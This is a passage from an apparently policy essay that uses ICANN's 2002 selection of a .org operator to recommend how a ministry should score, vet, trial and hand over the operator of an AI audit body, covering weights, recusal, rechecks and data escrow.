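| Recognition | 6: two foreign regulators have used its data | 5: one regulator has used its data |

Even when the evidence is good, the ranking can depend on how it is counted. In 2002 IMS/ISC, a joint bid by two non-profits, came first for public support with 420 endorsements from individuals and none from organisations. The assessors counted each organisation's endorsement as five individual ones. If they had counted it as 17, a rival bid, Unity, would have come first. The ministry should therefore publish its counting method along with the weights.

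The panel should also rely as little as possible on written promises. Gartner scored only what bidders had told ICANN. When IMS/ISC complained that nobody had looked at any bidder's code or logs, ICANN answered that such checks had never been part of the process. A panel choosing an AI operator can do better by watching each candidate carry out a short evaluation.

### Who scores, and who steps aside

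The ministry could copy ICANN's division of labour. Testing specialists would run the competence trial, lawyers and accountants would check independence and finances, and people from hospitals and patient groups would score community backing. Each team would submit its scores before seeing the other teams' scores.

The NCDNHC argued that representatives of non-commercial users could judge support among those users better than commercial consultants could. The argument is fair, but the NCDNHC also had something to gain, since its team noted whether each bidder offered a relationship with it. No patient group that belongs to the consortium should have anyone on the panel.

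ICANN's recusal rule covered only directors with a direct financial interest. Two of the directors who abstained in 2002 headed ISOC chapters in Ghana and Mexico. ICANN's lawyer told them they could vote, but they disclosed their roles and stayed out of the discussion as well. The ministry should require the same disclosure and full recusal from anyone who works for a candidate, has done so in the past two years, or holds office in an affiliated body. It should also appoint substitutes at the start, in case someone has to withdraw partway through. The co-chair of the community assessors resigned over a possible conflict after he had done much of his scoring (*Harold Feld's Resignation from NCDNHC Evaluation Team*).

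The public should be able to comment first on the draft criteria and weights, and later on the draft scores. When ICANN chose between bidders in 2002, comments on the draft scores helped find mistakes. Gartner had missed some of one bidder's answers because they were in appendices, and the community assessors raised another bidder's mark for governance from 2 to 5. ICANN refused to consider new promises at that stage, since the other bidders would have needed a chance to improve their own offers.

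### Trial, renewal and handover

Suppose the ministry uses the 40% weight and appoints the consortium. The ministry has seen only one short evaluation and a lot of documents, so it should start with a trial of perhaps two years. During the trial, an outside team would repeat some of the consortium's evaluations. If one in five contained a serious error, rechecking five would give a 67% chance of finding at least one of them, and rechecking ten would give 89%. The ministry should publish the criteria for passing before the trial begins.

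A review after 15 months would leave nine months for a handover if the consortium failed. Good testers may not want to leave secure jobs for a two-year trial, so the ministry might have to guarantee them some pay if the trial fails. The institute could agree to stay in reserve, as NeuStar and Global Name Registry in effect did when ICANN's staff named them second and third choices.

If the consortium passed, it could have a five-year term, with a new open competition before the term ends. A long-standing operator has a large advantage in such a competition and may not prepare seriously for losing it. In 2002 one bidder planned to keep VeriSign as its technical contractor for at least three years. The bidder submitted a single page on the transition, and Gartner pointed out that the page did not discuss the next change of contractor. The ministry should require a full handover plan from every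 bidder, including the current operator.

ICANN asked bidders about data escrow, which means leaving up-to-date copies of records with a third party. The operator of an AI audit body could deposit its files every month, including any unresolved complaints. But many of these files would contain developers' secrets or patients' details, and a developer might refuse to let the next operator see them. Developers and hospitals should therefore agree to the transfer when they first supply the material. The third party would also have to keep test questions secret, because a developer that obtained them could train its model to pass.

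A copy is useful only if somebody else can work from it, so once a year the ministry could ask the institute to repeat one old evaluation using only the deposited files. If the institute couldn't reproduce the result, the ministry would know what was missing while the consortium's staff were still there to explain. In a real handover, the two operators should overlap for a few months. The old one would finish evaluations that are nearly done, and the new one would start all the others.

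### Does scoring hide the politics?

A total of 7.2 is less scientific than it looks, because the 9 for community backing is an opinion and the 40% weight is a decision about whose trust matters most. ICANN's staff recommendation in 2002 depended on a judgment about how much technical risk to accept for the sake of a popular operator, though the staff described it as objective. The community assessors considered giving no overall ranking, but published two, made by different methods, so that the board would not look only at the final order. In the first version of their assessment, NCDNHC's *ORG Divestiture* (2002), the two methods put different bidders second.

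Without scores, however, the judgment would be much harder to identify. A minister could appoint the institute as "the strongest candidate overall", and nobody could tell which quality decided it. Published scores and weights let a patient group see exactly how much its support counted and argue that it should have counted for more. More than 20 years later, anyone can still work out from ICANN's tables why Unity lost.

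Scores reveal less if the panel adjusts them to get the result it wants. Suppose that, under the 40% weight, it gave the institute 6 instead of 5 for community backing and the consortium 8 instead of 9. The institute would then win by 7.0 to 6.8, and neither change would look suspicious. Using separate teams and publishing a reason for every score make such adjustments harder. The minister should still be free to appoint the runner-up, as ICANN's board was free to reject its staff's advice. But she should have to say publicly which score she disputes or why she is departing from the published weights.
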